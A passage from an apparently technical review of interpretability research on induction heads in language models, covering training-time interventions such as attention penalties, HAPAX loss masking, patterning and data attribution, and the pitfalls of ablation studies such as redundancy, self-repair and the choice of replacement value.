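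The copying penalty could miss heads that copy over shorter distances, or only in ordinary text, because it uses random tokens that repeat at distances of at least 50. Aoyama and Wilcox chose this minimum distance to avoid suppressing other behaviours. The prefix-matching score might miss these heads too, because it also uses random tokens.

Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that some decline in fit may have remained because the suppression was incomplete. Their penalties nearly eliminated the attention patterns they measured, but other changes that normally accompany the phase change, such as memorisation, may still have occurred. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because they could attribute any remaining decline to something the penalty missed. An independent measure of memorisation in the penalised models would make it testable.

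A penalty can also suppress too much. Grammatically related words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may affect related factors, but say that it targets syntax as directly as possible. They also say that grammatical ability may be caused by a structure closely associated with the attention pattern, not by the pattern itself. In their experiments, grammatical ability always appeared after the pattern, even when they changed the time at which the pattern formed.

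That reply doesn't rule out a shared dependence on nearby words. Penalising unrelated pairs of words at the same distances would be a better test. But a loss of attention to nearby words is unlikely to explain the improvement for reading times, because biasing attention towards recent words made surprisal fit human reading better in studies that Aoyama and Wilcox cite.

### Side effects on training

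A penalty can also disturb learning in ways that have little to do with the pattern. Aoyama and Wilcox first considered alternating between ordinary text and the copying penalty, but this made training very unstable, so they added the penalty at every step. The models' use of context still dropped sharply at about 64 million tokens, when induction heads would normally form. Aoyama and Wilcox suspect that copying briefly began to emerge and triggered the penalty. Measuring the models at that moment would have exaggerated the lasting damage.

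Chen and colleagues got their worst results when they lifted the penalty in the middle of an abrupt change. They suggest that a bad optimiser step at such a moment can do lasting harm. If so, poor performance afterwards may reflect the timing of the intervention more than the importance of the attention pattern.

These side effects are hard to avoid because a penalty adds a gradient that ordinary training would not produce. Loss masking, which excludes chosen tokens from the training loss, removes a reason to learn the pattern without adding a gradient against it.

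## Withholding the training signal

A researcher can also leave the network alone and change what the training loss rewards. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at position $t$, ordinary training minimises the plain average. A data intervention gives each position its own weight:

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

A weight of 0 masks a token, so the model still uses it as context but isn't trained to predict it. A weight of 2 or 4 is roughly equivalent to training the model on that prediction several times.

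### Masking repeated pairs

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used masking to test whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on the burst of induction heads early in training. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It masks every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context:

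$$w_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (x_{s-1}, x_s) = (x_{t-1}, x_t) \text{ for some } 1 < s < t, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In "the cat sat while the cat slept", HAPAX masks the loss on the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. The second "the" still counts toward the loss, because "while the" is new. "Slept" also counts, because an induction head would have predicted "sat" there.

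HAPAX removes from the loss every position where copying the token that followed an earlier match gives the right answer. These masked positions add no gradient against copying, but such copying is wrong wherever the loss still applies, so training teaches the model to avoid repeating pairs. This side effect matters for several of the results below.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried more direct methods. When they penalised prefix-matching attention on ordinary text, the models read the same information from a neighbouring position and could still copy. They also reset any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model trained this way ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. The models kept relearning to copy as long as copying helped them predict the training data.

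### What happened to copying

For the main comparison, Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, using Pythia's architecture, settings and training corpus. Training ran for 19,900 steps and 41.7 billion tokens per model. In the HAPAX run, 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) were repeats and were excluded from the loss.

The copying test used 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens. Each sequence was repeated without its last token, which the model had to predict. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point in training. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps.

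Even the heads that still matched prefixes often failed to copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. One would expect this from a loss that penalizes copying.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens also gives the model less to learn from. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of masked positions in each context, chosen at random. At step 5,000, it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's low accuracy was therefore due to which tokens were masked rather than how many. The control run stopped at that step, so it covers the period when copying normally emerges but not the rest of training.

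HAPAX left about a third of the normal copying ability in place. One reason may be that some heads slightly tend to match prefixes before any training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4, which contains a previous-token head, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and patched it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the top five prefix matchers in the finished model. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a split word, so training with HAPAX still encourages them to form.

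### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer, such as naming a country's capital. They call these tasks abstractive, as opposed to extractive tasks, where the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt.

Some abstractive tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the five examples, so a model can score points by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran every task a second time, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

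| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Spelling rules and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and ordered lists (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
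| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

HAPAX's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% is probably exaggerated. In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation usually precedes every answer. Giving an answer that appeared in an example would therefore repeat a pair of tokens, which HAPAX trains the model to avoid. Avoiding those answers helps when the correct answer is never among the examples.

This effect can be strong, as in a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. When judging whether a text is positive or negative, the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% in the standard version of the task and 86.7% when the examples excluded the right answer. In the second version, every example has the wrong answer as its label, so the model can do well just by not repeating what it has seen.

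The word-form and translation tasks make a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely repeat and the scores barely differ between the two versions. HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on both groups. It formed past tenses with 78.2% accuracy, against 55.3%, and plurals with 76.6%, against 63.9%. The ordinary model may have lost some points by wrongly copying an example, but these figures hardly suggest that HAPAX had missed a necessary stage. All the models also improved on most tasks with five examples instead of one, so they were learning from the prompt and not just recalling facts.

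The final HAPAX model also had function-vector heads, and removing them lowered its few-shot accuracy. This is the closest anyone has come to the experiment that Yin and Steinhardt suggested. Function-vector heads don't seem to need the usual burst of induction heads, but they might still need the one strong induction head and the weaker ones that remained in the HAPAX model.

A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying by 89%. Accuracy on the 34 tasks dropped to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the answer was kept out of the examples, though the model still got 29.1% of capitals right, close to the ordinary model's 29.6%. Şahin and colleagues note that such broad masking also discards useful training signal unrelated to copying. Without a random-masking control of the same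 size, the drop can't be attributed to the loss of induction heads.

The main results come from one random seed, but Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Eight or nine heads exceeded 0.8 in those ordinary models, compared with one or two in the HAPAX models. When the examples did not contain the answer, both kinds of model stayed below 3% accuracy until step 3,000 and then improved together. At 2.8 billion parameters, HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard tasks and the ordinary model 23.0%. The results agree in direction across all four pairs of runs, though four is a small sample.

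### What the token-loss difference picks up

The HAPAX models hardly learn in context by Olsson and colleagues' measure. In the two additional ordinary runs, the token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. Under HAPAX, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, which means the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Repeated pairs become more common as a text goes on, and these models underestimate their probability.

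Şahin and colleagues conclude that the sudden rise in ordinary training mainly reflects learning to copy. This is convincing because the HAPAX model lost the rise but could still do abstractive tasks. Nearly a third of the tokens in the corpus complete a repeated pair, enough for copying to dominate an average. Having fewer supervised tokens doesn't alone explain HAPAX's higher loss. At step 5,000, the randomly masked model had a validation loss of 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while HAPAX was at 3.76.

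One proposal is to calculate the measure only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model shows no sudden rise and the two models score about the same.

The restricted measure is also biased. The selection rule excludes far more possible continuations by the 500th token than by the 50th, and a model trained with HAPAX has learned to use this, so some of its improvement with context could come from ruling out repeats. The measure provides good evidence that copying causes the jump in ordinary training, but it is less suitable for comparing an ordinary model with a HAPAX one.

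### Calculating which tokens to reweight

HAPAX uses a rule derived from the definition of an induction head. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) instead calculates the weights from a trained model.

They first describe each head by a number $\mu_i$, the average rise in loss when that head's weights vary randomly around their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. They then estimate how much each $\mu_i$ would change if a given token had slightly more weight in the training data. These sensitivities, which they call susceptibilities, form a matrix $\chi$. For small changes $dh$ in the weighting,

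$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad \text{so} \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. Suppose there are only two heads and two kinds of text, with

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first head's number by 1 takes 0.5 units of extra weight on the first kind of text. Raising the second head's number by 1 takes 2 units on the second kind, because that head responds weakly. A large change also makes the method less reliable, because the method assumes that responses are proportional to the change in weight.

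Wang and Murfet tried this on a model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs. One direction in the susceptibilities separated word endings from repeated patterns, such as a technical term from its second appearance onwards. They gave the tokens at the repeated-pattern end a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each weight. Induction heads almost never formed at a weight of 0. At higher weights, they formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while those with the normal weight of 1 had one or occasionally two.

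Patterning and HAPAX choose tokens in very different ways, so their agreement is reassuring. But patterning first requires measurements on a trained model, and the direction it found isn't purely about induction. The corresponding pattern in the model's weights contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model, so changing the token weights may have altered other heads as well.

Wang and Murfet also asked whether the training data could determine which of two algorithms a model learns. They trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right just by counting brackets, and its answers on the omitted sequences showed which method it had learned.

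In Bayesian learning theory, when solutions A and B have the same loss on $n$ examples, the odds between them depend mainly on a quantity $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient:

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A) \log n.$$

A solution has a low $\lambda$ if many small changes to its weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that would raise $\lambda$ for one method more than for the other, generated more of them, and trained 100 models on each data set. Accuracy on the omitted sequences averaged 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 when they added sequences that were almost nested, so all 100 models counted brackets. It rose to 0.497 when they instead added sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

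The second data set worked, but for a different reason than intended. It was designed to raise $\lambda$ for counting, but it lowered $\lambda$ for both methods, and more so for nesting. The calculation correctly predicted the direction of the change but not the mechanism. Even so, data on which both methods give identical answers can determine which one a model learns.

### Scoring individual training samples

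To trace a head back to the text that produced it, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, score training samples one by one. Suppose a sample $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. The best weights then shift by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$, where the Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $f$ measures how well a head does its job, the chain rule gives the sample's influence on it:

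$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f.$$

Here $\theta_h$ contains only the head's weights. For induction heads, $f$ is the amount the head directly adds to the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences. The full Hessian is far too large to invert, so Chen, Luo and Pan use an approximation.

Suppose a head has a single weight, the gradient of $f$ is 0.5, the gradient of the sample's loss is −0.2 and the curvature is 2. The influence is then $0.2 \times 0.5 / 2 = 0.05$, which is positive, so upweighting this sample should strengthen the head.

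The derivation assumes that training has already reached a minimum, which is false while a head is forming. Restricting it to one head's weights also ignores any effect a sample has through earlier heads. The scores are therefore predictions that need to be tested by retraining.

### Deleting and repeating influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan did this for Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every sample from the stretch of training in which the chosen head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, that meant 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained each model, either removing roughly the most influential tenth of the samples from the gradient or inserting them a second time.

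Deleting these samples delayed the head's formation, and repeating them sped it up. Deleting or repeating random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. But the head scores eventually reached similar levels in all the runs, so the samples only changed how fast the head formed.

The most influential samples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, code and apparent gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition alone doesn't explain their effect. Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and controlled for the type of text and its entropy. The control set sped up the head's formation less than the influential samples did.

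Influence was also spread widely, with the top 10% of samples accounting for at most half of the total. When Chen, Luo and Pan randomly masked 95% of the samples during the formation period, the induction score still rose noticeably. This explains why their deletions only delayed induction heads, while HAPAX and zero weights in patterning nearly prevented them. Deleting a tenth of the samples leaves plenty of repeated text, but the other two methods remove the reward for copying across the whole corpus.

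Tracking a single head can be misleading in larger models. In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 after the intervention while other heads grew stronger, so a researcher who watched only the weakened head would overestimate how much induction the model had lost. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by much more than 0.1.

Chen, Luo and Pan also used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the formation period by about 10% to 16%, depending on model size. The patterns came from the 14-million-parameter model's samples, but in the 160-million-parameter model they worked better than patterns from that model's own samples.

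### Adding copying practice

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, extra training on copying should improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each and the same compute for every model of a given size.

The training data combined ordinary text with short snippets, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In a second version the repeat ran backwards, and in a third it ran forwards or backwards with equal probability. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural sequences, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

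At the two smaller sizes, the snippets shifted induction heads to earlier layers and produced slightly more of them. Few-shot accuracy did not improve consistently. At 1 billion parameters, ordinary training did better on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list:

| Training data, 1B models | Standard benchmarks | 19 simple tasks | Perplexity | Change on simple tasks after removing top induction heads | After removing random heads |
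|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 24.2% | 20.0% | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| Forward snippets | 23.9% | 15.2% | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Backward snippets | 23.6% | 14.7% | 14.9 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Both directions | 24.3% | 14.9% | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Copying practice didn't help even with the ten tasks, out of 19, that ask for a word already in the prompt. At picking the first of three items, for example, the model trained on natural text scored 69.4% and the one trained on forward snippets scored 52.4%.

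Sabry and Belz distinguish between making a mechanism visible and making it "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it to perform the task. They infer from the ablations that ordinary training concentrates induction in a few essential heads, while snippets spread it over redundant ones. The evidence is mixed, because after subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the drops are 15.5, 11.9, 13.6 and 4.7 percentage points, and only the last, for the model trained on both directions, is clearly smaller. The claim that snippets amplify induction also fails at the largest size, where the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores and the best snippet model had six.

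A simpler explanation is that the snippets displaced useful text. Models trained on them had higher perplexity at every size, and Sabry and Belz acknowledge that this displacement may account for some of the difference. A control with random tokens that never repeat would help show how much. The result still suggests that more copying in the training data need not improve few-shot learning.

### Do induction heads support in-context learning?

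Chen, Luo and Pan say they have direct causal evidence for a link between induction heads and in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues, who measured different abilities, conclude that the link between the usual burst of induction heads and abstractive learning is weaker than researchers had thought.

| Study | Change to the data | Measure of in-context learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan | Delete or repeat influential samples | Loss at token 500 minus average loss over about the first 50 tokens, on Wikipedia text | Improves when induction heads form sooner, worsens when they form later |
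| Şahin and colleagues | Mask all repeated pairs | Few-shot accuracy when the model must generate the answer | Similar to ordinary training |

Chen, Luo and Pan's measure closely resembles the token-loss difference, with the sign reversed and a broader sample of early tokens, so copying raises a model's score. They also chose their samples to strengthen copying, so it is unsurprising that copying and the score moved together. Highly repetitive text could also have taught the models other ways to use context, and Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

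Both findings can be true. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations had already separated the two abilities in finished models, and HAPAX separates them during training. At least for the tasks and model sizes tested, HAPAX rules out the stronger claim that every model must go through the usual rapid formation of induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks.

HAPAX also damaged extractive few-shot tasks, so the difference between few-shot prompts and ordinary text doesn't explain which tasks it harmed. Accuracy at choosing the first of three items fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, and accuracy at picking out a person's name fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. Some of that damage may come from the model's learned tendency to avoid repetition, but the pattern is consistent with induction heads mattering most when the answer can be copied from the context.

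Trained models may also rely on induction heads more than learning requires. Sabry and Belz cite Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing a small share of the induction heads from trained models cut the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. An ordinary model may use induction heads for these tasks because it already has them, while a model trained without many of them learns another method.

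Testing Chen, Luo and Pan's retrained models on abstractive tasks would probably reveal little, because the largest has only 160 million parameters and Şahin and colleagues' ordinary 1-billion-parameter model scored just 20.6% on such tasks. A more promising test would modify HAPAX to also mask positions where copying gives the wrong answer, so that the loss would neither reward nor discourage copying. Because common words recur so often, this would exclude much of the text, and the comparison would need a randomly masked model trained to the end.

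## What these experiments cannot establish

Removing a head may change very little because another head does the same job, so a small change does not show that the head does little.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and heads A and B can each find the right one. The loss is 0.02 nats with both heads, 0.03 with either one alone, and 0.69 (the loss from random guessing) with neither. Removing either head raises the loss by only 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.67. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would rank both near the bottom in importance.

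The interaction term is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

$$I_{AB} = L_{-AB} - L_{-A} - L_{-B} + L = 0.69 - 0.03 - 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.65.$$

Almost the entire joint effect is interaction, which no single ablation can reveal.

Some of this interaction comes from the loss function rather than the heads. With two possible answers, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit difference in favour of the right one. The three losses correspond to differences of about 3.90, 3.49 and 0. If each head had added 1.95, either one alone would have given a loss of 0.13, and the interaction would still have been about 0.44. In the example, though, one head alone supplies 3.49 and the second adds only 0.41, so the heads do overlap. Calculating the interaction for the logit difference as well as the loss would help separate this overlap from the effect of the loss function.

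The sum of single-head scores can be too low, but it can also be too high when heads work in a chain. If an induction head depends on a single previous-token head, removing either might raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.69, and removing both would do no further harm. The single effects then add up to 1.34, twice the joint effect of 0.67, and the interaction is −0.67.

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Researchers can instead ablate groups of heads they suspect share a function, or ablate all but one head in a group, as Singh and colleagues did with redundant second-layer heads.

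### Five induction heads in six models

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found such groups from the weights alone. If one component writes to the residual stream with a matrix $W$ and a later one reads from it with a matrix $R$, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is high when the later component reads from the directions in which the earlier one writes. Grouping strongly coupled heads in GPT-2 small gave five communities. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five of the heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention.

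To measure copying, Wang showed each model 128 random tokens twice and subtracted the average loss on the second copy from that on the first. The table gives the share of this difference that disappeared when Wang replaced heads' outputs with their averages.

| Model | Top five induction heads removed | Whole community removed | As many random heads from outside the community removed |
|---|---|---|---|
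| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. The GPT-Neo result is hard to interpret because removing 32 random heads also destroyed most of the model's copying. Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than evidence.

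Removing the five best induction heads from GPT-2 medium has little effect on copying, but this doesn't show that induction heads hardly matter for copying. Wang attributes the small effect to compensation by other heads. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, probably has more than five induction heads. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads and still lost 41.3%.

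GPT-2 small shows both kinds of interaction. Removing its main previous-token head reduced the copying measure by 1.9%, and removing the community's other 24 non-induction heads reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the sum of 15.4%, probably because several heads can pass on information about the previous token. The 13.5% is rough, because removing one of Wang's five random comparison sets reduced the measure by 36.1%. The five induction heads and the other 25 behave more like a chain. Removing the induction heads reduced the measure by 60.8% and removing the other 25 reduced it by 72.9%, which adds up to 133.7%, well over the 94.7% that Wang observed for the whole community.

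### Later layers that compensate at once

Redundant heads may all contribute before anyone intervenes. In self-repair, later components respond to an ablation by changing what they do within the same run, without any learning.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the total effect on the predicted token's logit with the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit. For middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less.

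Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could teach the remaining parts to fill in. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness.

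They ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens, the later components overcorrected, and the correct logit rose.

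Part of the effect needs no backup component. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, which changes $S$ to a smaller $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this step,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

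Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the 2% rescaling restores 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

A small ablation effect doesn't show that the head contributed little to the intact model's prediction. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect helps, and so does freezing later components at their original values while ablating the head. Neither method is enough by itself, because a head that only supplies information to other heads can be essential but have no direct effect.

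### The value that replaces a head

An ablation's result also depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with. Consider a head that outputs 6 when answer A is right and 4 when answer B is right, where each answer is right half the time. Later layers convert this output $a$ into a logit difference of $4(a - 5)$ in favour of A. The intact model has a loss of about 0.02 nats. With the head's output set to its mean of 5, the model has no preference and a loss of 0.69 nats. With the output set to zero, the logit difference is −20, so the model is almost certain of B and its average loss is about 10 nats.

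Losing the head's information raises the loss by only 0.67 nats, but zero ablation raises it by almost 10. The excess arises because the later layers never received a zero during training and process it as overwhelming evidence for B. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

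Replacing a head's output with its mean can also mislead. Suppose a head outputs 10 when it finds a match, which it does in 30% of prompts, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 3, a value the later layers have never received and might process as a weak match. Zero would be a more natural replacement. The same is probably true for the dormant heads that Guo and colleagues studied, whose normal output is close to zero on most tokens.

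Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X;\, a),\; M(X)\big).$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M(X; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of constants. Any loss that zero, mean or resample ablation adds beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

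They compared the methods on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP layer at a time:

| Ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this ablation's effect (median) | Rank correlation with a targeted ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation exaggerated the effect about ninefold and mean ablation about threefold. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components correlates with the ranking from an ablation that replaced each component's value with its value on a matching prompt with different names. The low correlation for zero ablation suggests that it changes which components look important as well as how important they look.

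No formula gives the best constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if validation loss stops improving. The resulting constant is specific to the task and can still cause some spoofing, because every available value may pass some information to the later layers. Using the best constant also doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the example with two interchangeable heads, the best constant for A can't make A look more important, because B still produces the answer.

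Results from different ablation methods can differ by much more than scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero and resample ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons. A claim about a head is more credible if it holds under at least two ablation methods.

### When the rest of the model adapts

Training without a head produces a different model, because every weight can adjust to the head's absence, whereas optimal ablation adjusts only one vector. If the new model succeeds, the head wasn't necessary for learning the task, but a model trained with the head may still rely on it.

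A researcher can test for both possibilities by forking the run from a checkpoint and continuing training with the head disabled. The immediate rise in loss shows how much the checkpoint relied on the head, and the speed of recovery shows how readily other components can replace it. If the loss recovers within 20 steps, those components could probably almost do the head's job already. If recovery takes as long as the original learning did, the model probably had to relearn the mechanism.

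It is also ambiguous when a retrained model fails to learn an ability, because the time at which abilities emerge varies with the random seed. Both conditions should be run with several seeds, and training should continue well past the point where the slowest control run learns the ability before concluding that the retrained model cannot learn it.

### Damage that is not specific

An intervention can impair a behaviour through side effects that have little to do with that behaviour. Masking tokens reduces the amount of supervision, a penalty adds its own gradient, and a clamp stops some matrices from learning. The way a program averages the loss also matters. If it divides by the number of remaining tokens, each one counts about 1.46 times as much under HAPAX as in ordinary training. If it divides by the original number, the total gradient usually shrinks. Adam cancels much of a uniform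 change in gradient scale, but plain gradient descent does not.

Specificity can be hard to establish even in a finished model, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) show in *Thinking Sparks!*. They used circuit analysis to find heads that became active when a model learned to reason at length, then zeroed five to ten of them. For comparison, they also zeroed heads that were active only in the original model and heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

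| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads active only in the original model | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

Zeroing the reasoning heads of the smaller model lowered its scores on AIME and AMC, two mathematics competitions, but zeroing the trivia heads reduced both scores to zero, presumably because it broke the model altogether. Without the second test, the first would have looked like confirmation. In the larger model, every ablation raised the AIME score. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. Park and colleagues conclude from the differences between models that the heads are specific functional units, but these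 results don't establish that.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but much less consistent within a task. A researcher who shows that a behaviour needs a set of heads therefore also has to show that other behaviours need it less, as Guo and colleagues did for copying and bigrams.

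The most useful control is a random set of components that matches the chosen one in everything except the property under study. For heads, this usually means matching the number in each layer, and for masked tokens, it means matching the number in each context, as in the random-masking control for HAPAX. Using more random sets makes a chance result less likely. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than each of five random sets one time in six, but more than each of 100 random sets only about one time in 101. Wang used only five sets, but the gap was so large (94.7% for GPT-2's community against 4.9% for the most damaging random set) that luck is not a serious explanation.

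Varying the size of an intervention provides another check. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they write into the five induction heads and ablated increasing numbers of them:

| Neurons ablated | GPT-2 small | Matched random neurons (median) | Pythia-160m | Matched random neurons (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

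In GPT-2 small, ablating more of the chosen neurons steadily reduced copying, while the controls stayed near zero. The result in Pythia-160m is less clear. Ablating one random set of 300 neurons removed 17.9% of copying, and ablating the top 1,000 also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, so some of the damage was general.

A researcher can also restore one part while leaving the others removed. If the harm were general, restoring any part of the same size should help about equally. In Wang's results for GPT-2 small, removing all 30 heads of the community reduces the copying measure by 94.7%. Restoring the five induction heads brings back 21.8 percentage points, and restoring the other 25 instead brings back 33.9. Neither group alone recovers even half of the ability, as one would expect if both are needed.

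The equivalent in training is to lift a penalty or unmask the tokens, then continue training. If the model then learns the behaviour at the normal speed, the intervention probably did no lasting harm to its ability to learn it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

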